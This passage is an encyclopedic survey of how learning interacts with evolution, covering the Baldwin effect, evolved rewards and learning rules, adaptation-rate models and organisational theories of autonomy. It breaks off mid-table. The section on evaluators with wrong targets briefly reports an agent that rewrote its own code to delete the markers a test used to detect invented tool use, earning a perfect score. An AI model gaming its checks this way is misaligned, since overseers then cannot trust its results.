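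One argument for this view is that learning can draw on far more information than selection can. *Learning and evolution* points out that selection works with a single number per life, the agent's offspring count or its score, while the agent receives information through its sensors the whole time. A robot that reads eight sensors 10,000 times takes in 80,000 readings, but selection responds only to how many copies the robot leaves. However, the readings indicate only very indirectly how well the robot is doing or what it should change. To learn from them, the robot needs some way of telling good outcomes from bad ones, and it has to inherit at least the beginnings of one.

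Biology offers a parallel in how bodies develop. Erden (2025), in *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI*, explains that a genome is more a set of processes by which cells respond to their surroundings than a blueprint. When a limb forms, only the precursors of bone and skin are present at first, and the other tissues grow around them in response to their signals. A mutation that changes the skeleton therefore doesn't need matching mutations in every other tissue.

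### The Baldwin effect

The psychologist James Mark Baldwin argued in 1896 that learning influences evolution, even though what an agent learns normally dies with it. Karimpanal (2020), in *Neuro-evolutionary Frameworks for Generalized Learning Agents*, gives the example of prey that can learn to avoid a predator. The individuals that learn soonest are the most likely to survive and reproduce, so the learning time shrinks over the generations until the animals avoid the predator more or less from birth. Learned changes never enter the genome in this process, which is known as the Baldwin effect.

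Hinton and Nowlan (1987), in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, tested the idea on a problem chosen to be extremely hard for selection. Each simulated organism has a neural network with 20 possible connections. Only one of the 1,048,576 possible arrangements is useful. An arrangement with 19 correct connections is worth no more than one with none, so selection has no gradual improvements to build on.

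Each connection has its own gene, which can be 1 (the connection is present), 0 (it is absent) or ? (it is left open for learning to set). The useful network has all 20 connections. On every learning trial, an organism sets its open connections at random, and it keeps the useful network if it finds it. *How to Shift Bias* reports a population of 1,000 organisms, 50 generations and up to 1,000 trials per life. An organism born with the useful network has a fitness of 20, and one that never finds it has a fitness of 1. For an organism that finds it by learning, each trial used lowers its fitness from 20 by 0.019.

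An organism with even one 0 can never find the network. For organisms without any 0s, the prospects depend on how many connections are open:

| Open connections | Chance of success in 1,000 trials | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1% | 1.01 |
| 15 | 3% | 1.3 |
| 10 | 62% | 7.9 |
| 5 | almost 100% | 19.4 |
| 0 | no trials needed | 20 |

Without learning, every organism has a fitness of 1 unless it inherits the complete solution. Learning makes fitness rise steadily as an organism inherits more of the solution, so selection can favour organisms that are only close to it. If a quarter of all genes start out as 0, only about 3 organisms in 1,000 have no 0s, but that is enough for selection to start. The 0s had disappeared by about generation 20, according to the summary in *Cooperation as well as learning* (2024). After 50 generations, the average organism had eleven 1s, nine open connections,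 and a fitness of about 11.6. In Hinton and Nowlan's runs without learning, the population never solved the problem.

Hinton and Nowlan argue that one learning trial can help the search almost as much as producing a new organism, and takes far less time and energy. Learning didn't reduce the total amount of searching, though. Fifty generations of 1,000 organisms make 50,000 organisms, enough to cover fewer than 5% of the possible arrangements, but with 1,000 trials each they could make up to 50 million guesses.

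Inheritance also does not fully replace learning. An organism with five open connections already has a fitness of 19.4 out of 20, so selection for fixing the last few is very weak. *Phenotypic Plasticity, the Baldwin Effect, and the Speeding up of Evolution* (2014) distinguishes two steps. Learning must first be worth having, and the learned trait must then become inherited. The simulation shows the first step clearly and the second only in part. The paper also describes the claimed speeding up of evolution as an illusion with computational roots, and it found no clear empirical evidence of Baldwin effects in nature.

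The claim that selection alone could not solve the problem also depends on how common the correct genes are at the start. *The revival of the Baldwin Effect* (2017) reports that, with the same population size and number of genes, an evolutionary algorithm has a reasonable chance of producing the correct genotype if correct genes start at a frequency above about 0.4. Once that genotype appears, it spreads rapidly throughout the population, although Hinton and Nowlan had expected mating to break up good combinations before they could spread.

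They acknowledged that their example was extreme. They wrote that the Baldwin effect matters only where selection would work poorly without learning, and that nobody knows how common such cases are. Their organisms also learn by blind guessing, which is about the weakest form of learning, and a better method would make the effect stronger.

Hinton and Nowlan also assume that the organism can recognise the useful network when it finds it, and this assumption matters more for the wider argument. They mention in a footnote that this ability must exist before the Baldwin effect can begin, but they don't explain where it comes from.

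### Inherited evaluations and rewards

A possible answer is that selection also produces the ability to evaluate. Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, asked whether agents could learn when natural selection was the only feedback. As *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains, each of their agents inherits the starting weights of two neural networks. The action network determines what the agent does. The evaluation network rates the agent's situation and stays fixed for life. Learning adjusts the action network so that actions leading to better-rated situations become more likely.

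Suppose an agent inherits an evaluation network that rates being near food highly. It does not need to inherit knowledge of how to reach food, because it will learn whatever movements bring food closer. An agent whose evaluation network rates being near predators highly will learn to approach them just as efficiently and will probably leave no offspring, so nobody has to decide which evaluation is right.

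Ackley and Littman found that populations with both learning and evolution were more successful at adapting and surviving to the end of the simulation than populations with only one. This makes sense because an agent that can't learn acts all its life on the network it inherited, while agents that learn without evolution get better at pursuing their evaluations, but selection never improves those evaluations. They also ran one well-adapted population far beyond the original time limit to study its long-term stability. The experiment covered one artificial world, so it shows that selection can produce useful evaluations but not how often it will.

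In 2010 the computer scientists Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis, Andrew Barto and Jonathan Sorg put the idea in general terms. They separate fitness, which depends on an agent's whole history, from reward, the signal from which the agent learns moment by moment. The best reward function is the one whose learners end up with the highest fitness on average across the environments they may encounter:

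$$r^{*} = \arg\max_{r}\ \mathrm{E}\,[\,F(h)\,], \qquad h = \text{the life of an agent that learns from } r$$

The best reward need not resemble fitness. A hypothetical agent can eat plants worth 1 unit of energy each or hunt prey worth 5 units each, but it needs 100 attempts to learn to hunt. If it lives for 50 attempts, it gets 50 units from plants or nothing from hunting. If it lives for 500, it gets 500 units from plants or 2,000 from hunting. Selection on energy would therefore give short-lived agents a stronger taste for plants than for prey, although each prey animal contains five times as much energy, because they have no time to learn to hunt. Selection can likewise favour agents that enjoy exploring or playing, even though these activities may bring no energy at the time.

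Karimpanal asks which rewards would evolve if the only requirement were the ability to copy oneself. Agents averse to copying themselves would disappear. Among the rest, those that found food rewarding or predators unpleasant would live longer and have more time to make copies. On this account, a wish to stay alive evolves because it helps with copying, as a taste for food does. Karimpanal argues for this but reports no experiments.

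Yuji Kanagawa and Kenji Doya (2024) tested a version of this idea with simulated foragers. Each agent inherits weights that determine how rewarding it finds food and movement. It then learns how to behave through reinforcement learning, trying actions and coming to repeat those that bring reward. Eating raises its energy and moving lowers it. The simulation has no fitness function, but energy affects when agents die and when they reproduce. Offspring inherit the reward weights with small mutations but none of what their parent learned.

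From random starting weights, the population evolved a positive reward for food. The weights for movement formed two groups. One was slightly negative, as expected when moving uses energy. The other was strongly positive, which is surprising because a reward for movement can make an agent too active to forage efficiently. Selection through births and deaths evidently allows rewards that an engineer would consider faulty, perhaps because an agent rewarded for moving at least finds food while it is learning.

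A later simulation, *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (2025), adds predators and an inherited reward for what an agent sees. In each step, the agents choose their movements, and the program updates their energy and then determines births and deaths. An agent dies if its energy falls below zero, and otherwise with a probability that depends on its age and energy. Prey first evolved a liking for the sight of their own species. Something like fear, a dislike of seeing predators, appeared only later. Staying with the group seems to have provided much of the protection that fear would have.

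An evolved reward is a proxy for leaving copies, and the agent learns to pursue that proxy. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* describes evolution as slowly aligning the reward with fitness, and notes that when agents evolve together, each agent's fitness also depends on what the others do. The reward may therefore have to keep changing as the other agents change. Until it catches up, a learner can become very good at something that no longer helps it or its lineage.

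### Evolved learning rules

Selection can also act on how learning itself works. In 2020 Elias Najarro and Sebastian Risi evolved the plasticity of a neural network, meaning how its internal parameters change during the agent's lifetime, and left the connection weights themselves to chance. Their agent was a simulated four-legged walker. At the start of every life its connections had random weights, so it could not walk. Each connection then changed according to its own inherited rule:

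$$\Delta w = \eta\,(A\,x\,y + B\,x + C\,y + D)$$

$x$ and $y$ are the activity of the neurons on either side of the connection. The five numbers $\eta$, $A$, $B$, $C$ and $D$ are part of the genome, and were selected by how far the agent walked. The agent received no reward while walking. Its connections changed only in response to network activity, and a usable gait emerged in fewer than 100 time steps.

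During evolution, the walkers had either an intact body or damage to one front leg. Najarro and Risi then damaged the other front leg, which no ancestor had experienced. The plastic network still walked, though less far. A network with fixed evolved weights walked further than the plastic one on the two familiar bodies but barely moved on the new one. The new damage mirrored the old, so the experiment is only modest evidence that plasticity helps with very different damage.

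*Breaching the Bottleneck* (2024) describes evolved agents that could learn through reinforcement learning or through neuromodulation, in which some neurons send signals that control how other neurons' connections change. By the end of evolution, the agent examined had a reinforcement-learning rate of zero. It learned from information other than reward, and did much of it within the first trial. An agent trained from scratch with ordinary reinforcement learning needed over 3,000 trials to reach high performance, and the evolved agent learned more than 300 times faster. Agents that evolved with reinforcement learning alone fell between the two, reaching rewards of about 0.7 in their 50-trial lifetimes.

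The evolved agent learns quickly because it is specialised. It learns only what varies between the tasks its ancestors faced, and the rest is built into its genome. A general learner has much more to learn because it starts with far fewer assumptions, but it could also cope with other kinds of task. Selection for fast learning can therefore produce agents that depend heavily on the environment in which they evolved.

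Evolution can prepare an agent for learning without visibly improving its performance at birth. *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (2025) describes networks that had to balance a pole. Before learning, networks produced by nested evolution and learning balanced it no better than untrained ones, but they responded differently to random situations. On a scale where 0 means identical distributions and 1 means no overlap, their responses were 0.41 away from the untrained network's and only 0.04 away from those of a network that a genetic algorithm had evolved to do the task.

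Supporters of the view that selection is enough can accept all these results. They can reply that learning rules are heritable, that selection spread them, and that a learner is an agent with a more complicated strategy. This is correct, and it explains why the walker has a learning rule that usually leads to walking. But it doesn't explain the particular weights that let the walker cope with its newly damaged leg, because selection never acted on those weights. Explaining them also requires describing what happened in the network during the walker's lifetime.

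### Populations with and without learning

Whether learning improves on selection depends on what one measures. In *Neuroevolution Arena* (2026), a recent counterpart to Ackley and Littman's comparison, one type of network reached training fitness of 335,000 and 299,000 in the two conditions with reinforcement learning, against 150,000 with evolution only. The score adds one point per time step of life, 10 points per reproduction and a small bonus for energy. It therefore rewards long lives generously, so the gap doesn't clearly show that learning is better.

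The other measurements are mixed. Agents lived for an average of 67.1 and 62.8 steps in the learning conditions and 29.1 in the evolution-only condition. But the evolution-only population was the largest, with 6,008 agents against 5,071 and 4,905, and it varied less between runs, by about 5% of the mean instead of 16%. Learning helped individuals live longer without producing larger populations, and a single fitness score would not show this difference.

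Selecting learners also takes a lot of computation, because each candidate has to learn before anyone can judge it. *EVOM* (2026) describes an evolutionary search for the architecture of networks that then learn to control simulated bodies. The search tests candidates briefly and trains the chosen design in full at the end. Larger populations didn't steadily improve the results, probably because choosing among more candidates relied more on brief, noisy tests. For one body, random search found designs that looked excellent during the search but gave far more variable results after full training.

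Learning is also not always necessary when conditions change. Shkolnikov (2026), in *Artificial Id*, gave simulated bodies a series of short-lived controllers with only 20 parameters each. When a controller expired, a mutated copy of a surviving controller replaced it in the same body, and controllers near food lasted longer. Halfway through a run of 100 controller lifetimes, Shkolnikov swapped the left and right signals of the food sensor. A population that could no longer change steered away from the food, while one that continued to mutate evolved a new response without any controller learning. Learning has an advantage when the environment changes quickly relative to the length of a generation, but these generations were short.

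### Three speeds of adaptation

In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Lo and Zhao calculate how much faster learning can be. They start from the Brennan-Lo model, in which a lineage grows fastest when its members choose an action exactly as often as it succeeds. The success probability $p$ then changes permanently. A small part of the population, the adapted lineage, already has the new best behaviour, and the rest still has the old one.

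They measure maladaptation by growth regret, the average log growth that a population loses per generation because its average behaviour $f$ differs from $p$:

$$\mathcal{R}_p(f) = p\log\frac{p}{f} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-f}$$

If $p$ rises from 0.5 to 0.75, a population that still chooses action $a$ half the time has a regret of 0.131. Near the optimum, regret is roughly proportional to the square of the distance from it, so halving the distance cuts regret to about a quarter.

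Under Darwinian evolution, every individual keeps its inherited behaviour, and only the sizes of the lineages change. The adapted lineage's log growth rate is 0.131 per generation higher than the other's, so its relative size grows by about 14% per generation. Once it makes up most of the population, the average distance from the optimum shrinks at a log rate of 0.131 per generation. Regret depends on the square of that distance, so it declines at twice the rate, 0.26 per generation.

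Under Lamarckian evolution, individuals also learn, and their offspring inherit what they learned. In each generation the maladapted lineage moves a fraction $\lambda$ of its remaining distance to the optimum. With $\lambda = 0.2$, its behaviour goes from 0.5 to 0.55, 0.59 and then 0.622. Each generation, the distance shrinks to 80% of its previous value, and the regret eventually shrinks to 64% of its previous value, a rate of $-2\log 0.8$, or 0.45. If every individual began with the same behaviour, the selection term of the Price equation would be zero, but the population would still adapt.

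Hinton and Nowlan described an obstacle to the genetic inheritance of learned skills in animals. Writing a learned skill into the genome would require working backwards through development and learning to find the genes that would produce it, which is generally very hard to compute. Artificial agents can avoid this problem because an experimenter can copy their learned weights directly into the next generation.

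Agent-directed evolution adds a search before the learning. The agent produces $n$ variants of its behaviour, each of which moves a random fraction of the way to the optimum. An evaluator picks the closest variant, which then learns as before. The difficulty parameter $\rho$ is the largest fraction of the distance that one variant can cover, so a higher value means an easier problem. With four variants and $\rho = 1$, the best variant covers 80% of the distance on average. Learning covers a fifth of what remains, leaving 16%, so behaviour moves from 0.5 to about 0.71 in a single generation. The long-run rate is

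$$0.45 + 2\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{1}{4}\right) \approx 4.6$$

| Mechanism | Rate per generation | Regret removed per generation in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | 0.26 | 23% |
| Lamarckian, $\lambda = 0.2$ | 0.45 | 36% |
| Agent-directed, four variants, $\rho = 1$ | 4.6 | 99% |

The order of the first two rows isn't guaranteed. In this example, the Lamarckian rate exceeds the Darwinian one only if $\lambda$ is above about 0.12. With slower learning, the maladapted lineage still improves enough to erase the adapted lineage's advantage. Selection between the two then fades, and the rest of the adaptation happens only as fast as learning. Weak learning can therefore reduce the long-run rate below what selection alone would achieve.

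### The delay when the adapted type is rare

Long-run rates leave out the time selection needs to get started. If only one individual in a million has the right behaviour, the population's average hardly changes for many generations, however large that individual's advantage. Lo and Zhao call this delay the seed penalty. In the example, the expected delay for a rare adapted lineage grows roughly as $\log(1/q_0)/0.131$, where $q_0$ is the lineage's initial share, so every tenfold reduction in that share adds nearly 18 generations.

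Inherited learning removes this dependence because the maladapted lineage can improve without being replaced. With $\lambda = 0.2$, regret falls to 1% of its initial value in 11 generations, even if no individual starts with the right behaviour.

Lo and Zhao simulated a change in $p$ from 0.40 to 0.60, with one individual in 10,000 given the new behaviour and $\lambda$ set to 0.1. Reducing regret to 1% of its initial value took about 145 generations under Darwinian evolution, 22 under Lamarckian evolution and 6.2 with a single variant per generation and $\rho = 0.5$. The Darwinian population spent 125 of its 145 generations reaching 10%, and regret fell fairly quickly once the adapted lineage had become common.

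This is probably the best quantitative argument for the position, but it depends on comparing a population without mutation to learners that always know which way to change. Small mutations of the old behaviour could let selection approach the new optimum in steps.

### Assumptions that favour search

The figure of 4.6 needs particular care because, in the model, every variant moves towards the optimum and the evaluator always identifies the best one. The evaluator must therefore, in effect, already have reliable information about the optimum. In *EVOM*'s experiments, by contrast, brief tests were so noisy that a larger population did not guarantee better results.

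The total rate also depends heavily on how far one variant can go. If $\rho$ falls from 1 to 0.5, four variants give a total rate of about 1.5 instead of 4.6, and adding more variants cannot raise it above 1.83. With $\rho = 1$ there is no upper limit, although each extra variant adds less than the one before.

The rates are per generation, and a generation with more search may take longer or use more resources. If the agent tests its variants one after another, and each test takes as long as the learning step, four variants make a generation five times as long. The rate per unit of time is then 0.45 with no variants, 1.22 with one and 0.92 with four, so one variant is the best choice. More search is worthwhile when each test uses few resources. When a variant uses a twentieth of the resources of the learning step and $\lambda$ is 0.1, Lo and Zhao find that the agent uses the fewest resources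 to adapt with nine variants at $\rho = 1$, five at 0.5 and none at 0.005. An agent trying to save resources should therefore search less on the hardest problems, because each attempt achieves little.

### Faster convergence on a wrong target

In every case so far, learning and search have moved behaviour towards the true optimum. Lo and Zhao also consider an evaluator with the wrong target. They prove that the agent then approaches the wrong target at the same rate as it would have approached the right one, and that more variants get it there faster. Its true regret settles at a positive level that extra search cannot reduce.

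Suppose the true optimum is 0.75 but the evaluator favours variants close to 0.9. With learning alone at $\lambda = 0.2$, behaviour starts at 0.5 and moves through 0.58, 0.64, 0.70 and 0.74 to 0.77, passing the true optimum between the fourth and fifth generations. Each step is an improvement by the evaluator's measure, even when it makes the agent worse off. With four variants and $\rho = 1$, behaviour overshoots in the first generation, reaching about 0.84 on average. In either case it ends near 0.9, where the true regret is 0.092, about 70% of what it was before any adaptation. Lo and Zhao mention a real case in which an agent that could rewrite its own code earned a perfect score by deleting the markers that a test used to detect invented tool use.

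This is a problem for the view that learning does the adapting. A learner adapts to its evaluation or reward, so if that is wrong, a better learner goes wrong sooner. Something outside the learner has to correct the error. In the model, natural selection does this, because individuals still reproduce according to how their actions turn out in the real environment. The adapted lineage, which stays at 0.75, outgrows the learners that converge on 0.9, and the population's regret eventually halves about every four generations.

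Selection corrects small errors more slowly than large ones. If the evaluator's target is 0.8, the learners lose so little growth that halving the population's regret takes about 47 generations. Selection can correct an error only if some lineage still has the right behaviour and reproduction depends on real outcomes. If the same mistaken evaluation determined which agents reproduced, selection would favour the error.

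## The case that selection cannot explain autonomy

Most of the robots described so far would have been the same kind of system if their experimenters had rewarded the opposite behaviour. A robot that earns points for avoiding food will evolve to avoid it, and nothing about the robot makes this a mistake, whereas a bacterium that swims away from sugar eventually breaks down. The organisational position starts from this difference. Its supporters, mostly theoretical biologists and philosophers, call a system autonomous if it produces and maintains the conditions of its own existence. They accept that natural selection shapes what organisms do, but they deny that being selected could give an agent goals of its own.

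### Autopoiesis and precariousness

The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the term autopoiesis, from the Greek for self-making, in the early 1970s. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produces the components that carry out those processes and a boundary between the system and its surroundings. A car factory is not autopoietic because, although its processes depend on one another, they produce cars, and people have to build and repair the factory.

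*Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (Jaeger, 2023) uses a free-living cell to illustrate circular dependence. The cell's metabolism makes proteins, lipids and other large molecules. Proteins fold into a working shape, and membranes assemble, only under the tightly controlled chemical conditions inside the cell. To keep those conditions steady, the cell has to move nutrients in and waste out, which requires a finished membrane and working transport proteins. If metabolism, the internal conditions or the transport fails, the other two soon fail.

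Later writers describe the same circle in terms of constraints. A constraint channels a process without being used up by it, as a pipe channels water or an enzyme directs a reaction. In an organism, each of these constraints depends on at least one other and helps to produce at least one other. Jaeger calls this organisational closure. The system is closed only in this respect, because it needs a constant supply of matter and energy from outside.

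This dependence makes an organism precarious, meaning it would fall apart if it stopped acting to maintain itself. A candle flame is precarious too, since its heat melts the wax and draws in the air that keep it burning. But a flame doesn't make its own wick, whereas an organism uses energy to build the structures that direct the energy.

Robot D, which recharges when its battery falls to 40%, appears to take care of itself in the same way. If it fails to recharge, it stops, but its wheels, chips and stored genome are still there a month later, and anyone can restart it by plugging it in. A cell that runs out of energy can't repair its membrane or replace its proteins, so it soon breaks down and can't be revived by supplying more energy.

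### Adaptivity and the conditions of agency

In 2005 the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo pointed out a gap in the theory of autopoiesis. Under its original definition, a system either keeps producing itself or disintegrates. A starving cell is as autopoietic as a well-fed one until it dies, so autopoiesis alone cannot explain what it means for the starving cell to be doing worse.

Di Paolo filled the gap with what he called adaptivity. An adaptive system can tell whether a change is taking it towards or away from the limit of what it can survive, and it acts on the difference before it reaches that limit. Suppose a cell dies when its energy store falls below 20 units, and the store is now at 50 and falling by 5 units a minute, so the cell has six minutes left. A merely autopoietic cell carries on as before and survives if it happens to drift into food. An adaptive cell responds to the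 fall, perhaps by changing direction, while it still has about 40 units. Swimming the wrong way is then a mistake, slight or serious, from the cell's own standpoint.

*Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) builds a definition of agency on these ideas. According to *Situated Agency* (McGann, 2014), its conditions are individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity.

Individuality means that the system marks itself off from its surroundings. A bacterium does so by making its own membrane, whereas a robot and its charger are a unit only because an observer counts them as one. Asymmetry means that the system is a source of its interactions with the environment. A bacterium that drives its flagella with its own energy meets this condition, unlike one carried along by a current. Normativity means that the activity can succeed or fail by a standard that comes from the system's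 own organisation. A tremor in someone's hand comes from that person and moves things in the world, but it can't succeed or fail by any such standard.

Barandiaran and colleagues define an agent as an autonomous organisation that adaptively regulates its relations with its environment and thereby helps to sustain itself. They think even very simple protocells, possible forerunners of living cells, can qualify. For example, a protocell might pump out ions to stop incoming water from bursting it.

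The definition includes no reference to genes or ancestors. So a protocell that a chemist has just assembled could be an agent without any history of selection, and a program might not be an agent even after 10,000 generations of selection.

The definition doesn't mention metabolism either, and Barandiaran and colleagues say that systems other than living organisms could have the required organisation. Di Paolo (2010), in *Robotics Inspired in the Organism*, asks whether habits could be autonomous at a level above the body. A habit such as pacing while on the telephone persists because the person keeps doing it, and fades if they stop. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, similarly traces agency from self-maintaining protocells up to human autonomy. So supporters of the organisational position who require an agent to build its own body will exclude nearly all artificial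 agents, while those who accept self-sustaining patterns of behaviour may not.

### Jaeger's argument about goals

Jaeger argues that an organism's most basic goal is to go on existing, and that nobody has to give it this goal because pursuing it is part of what a self-producing system does. An algorithm doesn't produce itself. People supply its instructions, objective, data and computational environment, so whatever it does, it does on their behalf. Jaeger allows that a program may choose between tasks without human help, but he thinks the purposes behind the choice always come from outside the program.

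By Jaeger's reasoning, evolving a controller instead of writing it changes only how its instructions came about. The evolved controller still doesn't build or repair the processor it runs on, the memory that holds it or the procedure that copies it. Removing the fitness function doesn't change this. Kanagawa and Doya's simulated foragers evolved without one, but a forager still died when a line of code removed it, whereas a cell dies because it can no longer produce its own parts.

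Jaeger accepts that selection often produces the well-adapted behaviour organisms need to survive. In his view, selection can explain why a bacterium swims up a sugar gradient rather than down, but the swimming serves a goal of the bacterium's own only because the bacterium is already a system that maintains itself.

Organisms that sacrifice themselves are difficult for this account to explain, because their basic goal is supposed to be staying alive. In a footnote, Jaeger explains most such cases by inclusive fitness: the organism dies for the benefit of offspring, relatives or other members of its species. This explanation relies on selection, and it is much the same as the one for the food-sharing robots. He shouldn't need it if an organism's most basic goal came entirely from its own self-maintenance.

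An algorithm's performance has little bearing on the argument about goals. Jaeger grants that algorithms may outdo people at particular tasks, and a program could do well at almost any task without having produced itself. Evidence about performance can, however, count against his separate prediction that algorithms will not match human general intelligence.

### Three claims about the limits of selection

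People who doubt that selection can explain autonomy often draw on older arguments about what selection can explain at all. Their case involves at least three claims, and some could be true even if others are false.

One argument is that selection sorts variants but does not create them. Rocha (1999), in *Syntactic Autonomy*, argues that selection needs a range of alternatives to act on, and that self-organisation supplies them. Systems with many interacting parts tend to settle by themselves into a limited number of stable patterns, and selection favours some of these over others. For example, a gene specifies a protein's chain of amino acids, but physics determines how the chain folds. In an evolved robot, the dynamics of the network and the physics of the body similarly turn a short list of numbers into a way of moving.

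All sides in the debate accept this claim, including those who think selection is enough, because they already rely on mutation. The claim shows that selection always works together with something else, but not that the combination can't produce autonomous systems.

The philosopher Elliott Sober argued in 1984 that selection explains the make-up of a population but not why any individual has the traits it has. Suppose a school admits children to a room only if they can read at a certain level. The rule explains why everyone in the room reads that well, but not why Sam, one of those children, does. Sam's lessons explain that. In the same way, scoring may explain why all 1,000 controllers in the last generation steer towards light, but controller 57 does so because it inherited its wiring from its parent.

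Karen Neander replied that Sober's claim overlooks cumulative selection, in which earlier rounds affect which variants can turn up later. Suppose that light-seeking requires change A followed by change B, and that B occurs in one copy in 1,000. If a single agent in each generation has A and leaves one copy, B will take about 1,000 generations on average to appear alongside it. If A is useful by itself and selection has spread it to all 1,000 agents, the chance that at least one copy in the next generation has both changes is

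$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 0.63$$

Selection made the combination of A and B far more likely to arise, even though it didn't cause the mutation. This also weakens the claim that selection only sorts, since earlier selection affects which variants are available to sort.

Sober and his defenders can accept the calculation. They answer that it explains why some agent has both changes, but not why controller 57 in particular has them. If selection had gone differently, controller 57's parent might never have existed. Controller 57 would then not have existed either, rather than existing with worse steering.

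Who is right depends on what counts as the same individual. Many philosophers hold that an organism could not have had different parents, which favours Sober. For artificial agents, this is partly a matter of convention. If "controller 57" means the program that descended from a particular parent, Sober's point holds. If it means the 57th place in the population, selection explains why a light-seeking program is in it, because a different program could have filled the same place. Shkolnikov's simulated bodies are an actual example of the second kind. Each body has a succession of controllers, and selection among them helps to explain why a given body ended up steering well.

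Sober's claim applies to legs and eyes as much as to autonomy, so it gives no particular reason to think that selection cannot explain autonomy.

A more relevant claim is that selection needs things that already persist and reproduce. Jaeger argues that an organism can take part in open-ended evolution only if it passes on its organisation to its offspring, which he calls organisational continuity. Natural selection therefore can't explain how the first such systems arose, because it had nothing yet to select.

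Rocha uses the mathematician John von Neumann's scheme for a self-reproducing machine to describe how demanding reproduction can be. The machine contains a description of itself. One part reads the description and builds what it describes, and another copies the description without reading it. Without a description, a system would have to copy itself by inspecting its own parts or by acting as a template. An enzyme, for example, would need to unfold so that its inner parts could be copied and then fold up again. Copying without a description becomes harder as systems become more complicated, so Rocha holds that open-ended evolution begins when systems have such descriptions and a code for reading them.

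In an evolutionary algorithm, the programmer provides the copying machinery before the first generation. Even Spiegelman's RNA molecules, which evolved without a score, depended on a copying enzyme that came from infected bacteria. (Self-copying programs have also appeared without anyone writing them, but in computing environments whose basic operations people had designed.)

The argument is sound, but it applies only to the origin of autonomy. Once there are simple cells that maintain themselves badly and reproduce, selection can favour those that maintain themselves better, and so help to explain most of the elaborate repair and regulation in a modern cell. Spiegelman's molecules also show that selection can act on things that are not autonomous, provided something copies them. The philosophical argument doesn't settle how much autonomy had to exist before selection could begin, which is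 a question about chemistry.

The organisational position holds that autonomy consists in how a system is organised now. Selection may explain much of how the system came to be organised that way, but that is a separate, historical question. If the same molecules came together by chance in the same arrangement, the resulting system would be just as autonomous. A cell without a membrane would not be autonomous, however long selection had acted on its ancestors.

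### Two accounts of function

Philosophers of biology have the same disagreement about whether history or present organisation determines what the parts of organisms are for. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping is its function.

On the selected-effects account, which Neander and Ruth Millikan developed, a trait's function is whatever earlier versions of it did that led to their being selected. Hearts are for pumping because animals whose hearts pumped well left more descendants. On the organisational account, a trait's function is what it now does to help maintain the system that maintains it. The heart circulates blood, the blood keeps the body alive, and the body keeps the heart supplied and repaired. Mossio and Bich argue that this circular dependence is enough to make biological organisation purposive, because the effects of its activity help determine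 the conditions of its own existence. According to *With Kant, Beyond Kant*, Immanuel Kant's idea of a natural purpose still strongly influences the debate about such purposes.

The two accounts nearly always give the same result for a healthy animal, but they give different results in unusual cases. If lightning assembled a perfect copy of a horse out of swamp water, the copy's heart would have the same function as any other horse's heart on the organisational account, but no function on the selected-effects account, because the copy would have no ancestors.

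The selected-effects account can more easily explain what has gone wrong when a heart stops pumping, because the heart's history still makes pumping its function. The organisational account has to find a standard for what the heart should do in the present, when the heart no longer contributes anything. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*, look for error in a lack of coordination between an agent's goals and its ways of acting. Their main example is the A-not-B error, in which an infant who has repeatedly found a toy at place A watches someone hide it at place B and still reaches for A. The practised reach now conflicts with the goal of getting the toy, so it counts as an error without any appeal to evolutionary history.

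Reproductive organs cause a different difficulty for the organisational account. They do little to maintain the individual that has them, and pregnancy can endanger it. Supporters can reply that the relevant system spans generations, because an organism passes on its organisation to its offspring. This is reasonable, but it makes the account depend on the lineage, which is also what selection acts on.

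### Di Paolo's inversion experiment

Artificial agents allow a more direct comparison of the accounts because their selection history is recorded. A good case is the controller that Di Paolo evolved for *Homeostatic adaptation to inversion of the visual field and other sensorimotor disruptions* (2000). *Accommodating Homeostatically Stable Dynamical Regimes* (2010) explains that the experiment was a minimal version of one that the psychologist J. G. Taylor had carried out on a person. People who wear goggles that swap left and right make mistakes at first but can learn to act normally again.

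Di Paolo's simulated robot approaches light, a behaviour called phototaxis. A neural network connects its light sensors to its motors, and each neuron's connections change only when the neuron's activity leaves its normal range. Di Paolo took the idea from the cyberneticist Ross Ashby, who had proposed that organisms adapt by altering their internal settings until their vital quantities are back within bounds.

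Di Paolo evolved the robots both to approach a long series of lights, one after another, and to keep their neurons within range while they did so. Their vision was the right way round throughout.

Di Paolo then inverted the robots' vision, swapping left and right. In the simplest kind of light-seeking controller, a light on the left makes the right wheel turn faster, so the robot turns left, towards the light. After the swap, the same light speeds up the left wheel, and the robot turns away. Di Paolo's robots likewise lost their ability to approach light. In most cases, this drove neurons out of range, and their connections began to change. The robots performed poorly for a long time, but they eventually adapted and approached lights again. They also eventually adapted to other disruptions, such as radical changes in the strength of their sensors and motors. Di Paolo described the results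 as promising but preliminary and said the model raised several unsolved questions.

The recovery is remarkable because the network receives no signal of whether the robot is getting closer to a light. Its connections change only in response to the activity of its own neurons. The mechanism works because evolution favoured networks whose neurons were stable during successful light-seeking, so failure tends to disturb them. The link between failure and instability is fairly loose. If the neurons settled back into range while the robot sat in the dark, the connections would stop changing and the robot would stay lost. If the inversion didn't disturb the neurons, the connections wouldn't change at all.

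Those who think selection is enough can argue that it explains the result. Selection supplied the network and explicitly favoured stable neurons, because stability was part of the score. On this view, the recovery is a heritable strategy operating in unusual circumstances. Those who think selection works by producing learners can add that the new connections arose within the robot's lifetime, as with the evolved learning rules.

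Organisational theorists can point out that none of the robot's ancestors had faced inverted vision, so selection cannot have favoured any of them for recovering from it. An account that mentions only ancestors also leaves out that the network's present loss of stability set off the changes and the return of stability ended them.

These explanations conflict little, since selection accounts for what the robot inherited and its own activity accounts for the connections it ended up with. An experimenter could test how much the recovery depends on selection for stability by evolving the same networks for light-seeking alone and then inverting their vision. If those robots recovered just as often, the link between stable neurons and light-seeking would not depend on having been part of the selection score.

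The accounts of function have different implications for the same controller. The table applies them to the connections that steer the robot. For the organisational account, it treats the stable pattern of neural activity as what the robot maintains.

| Steering connections | Selected-effects account | Organisational account |
|---|---|---|
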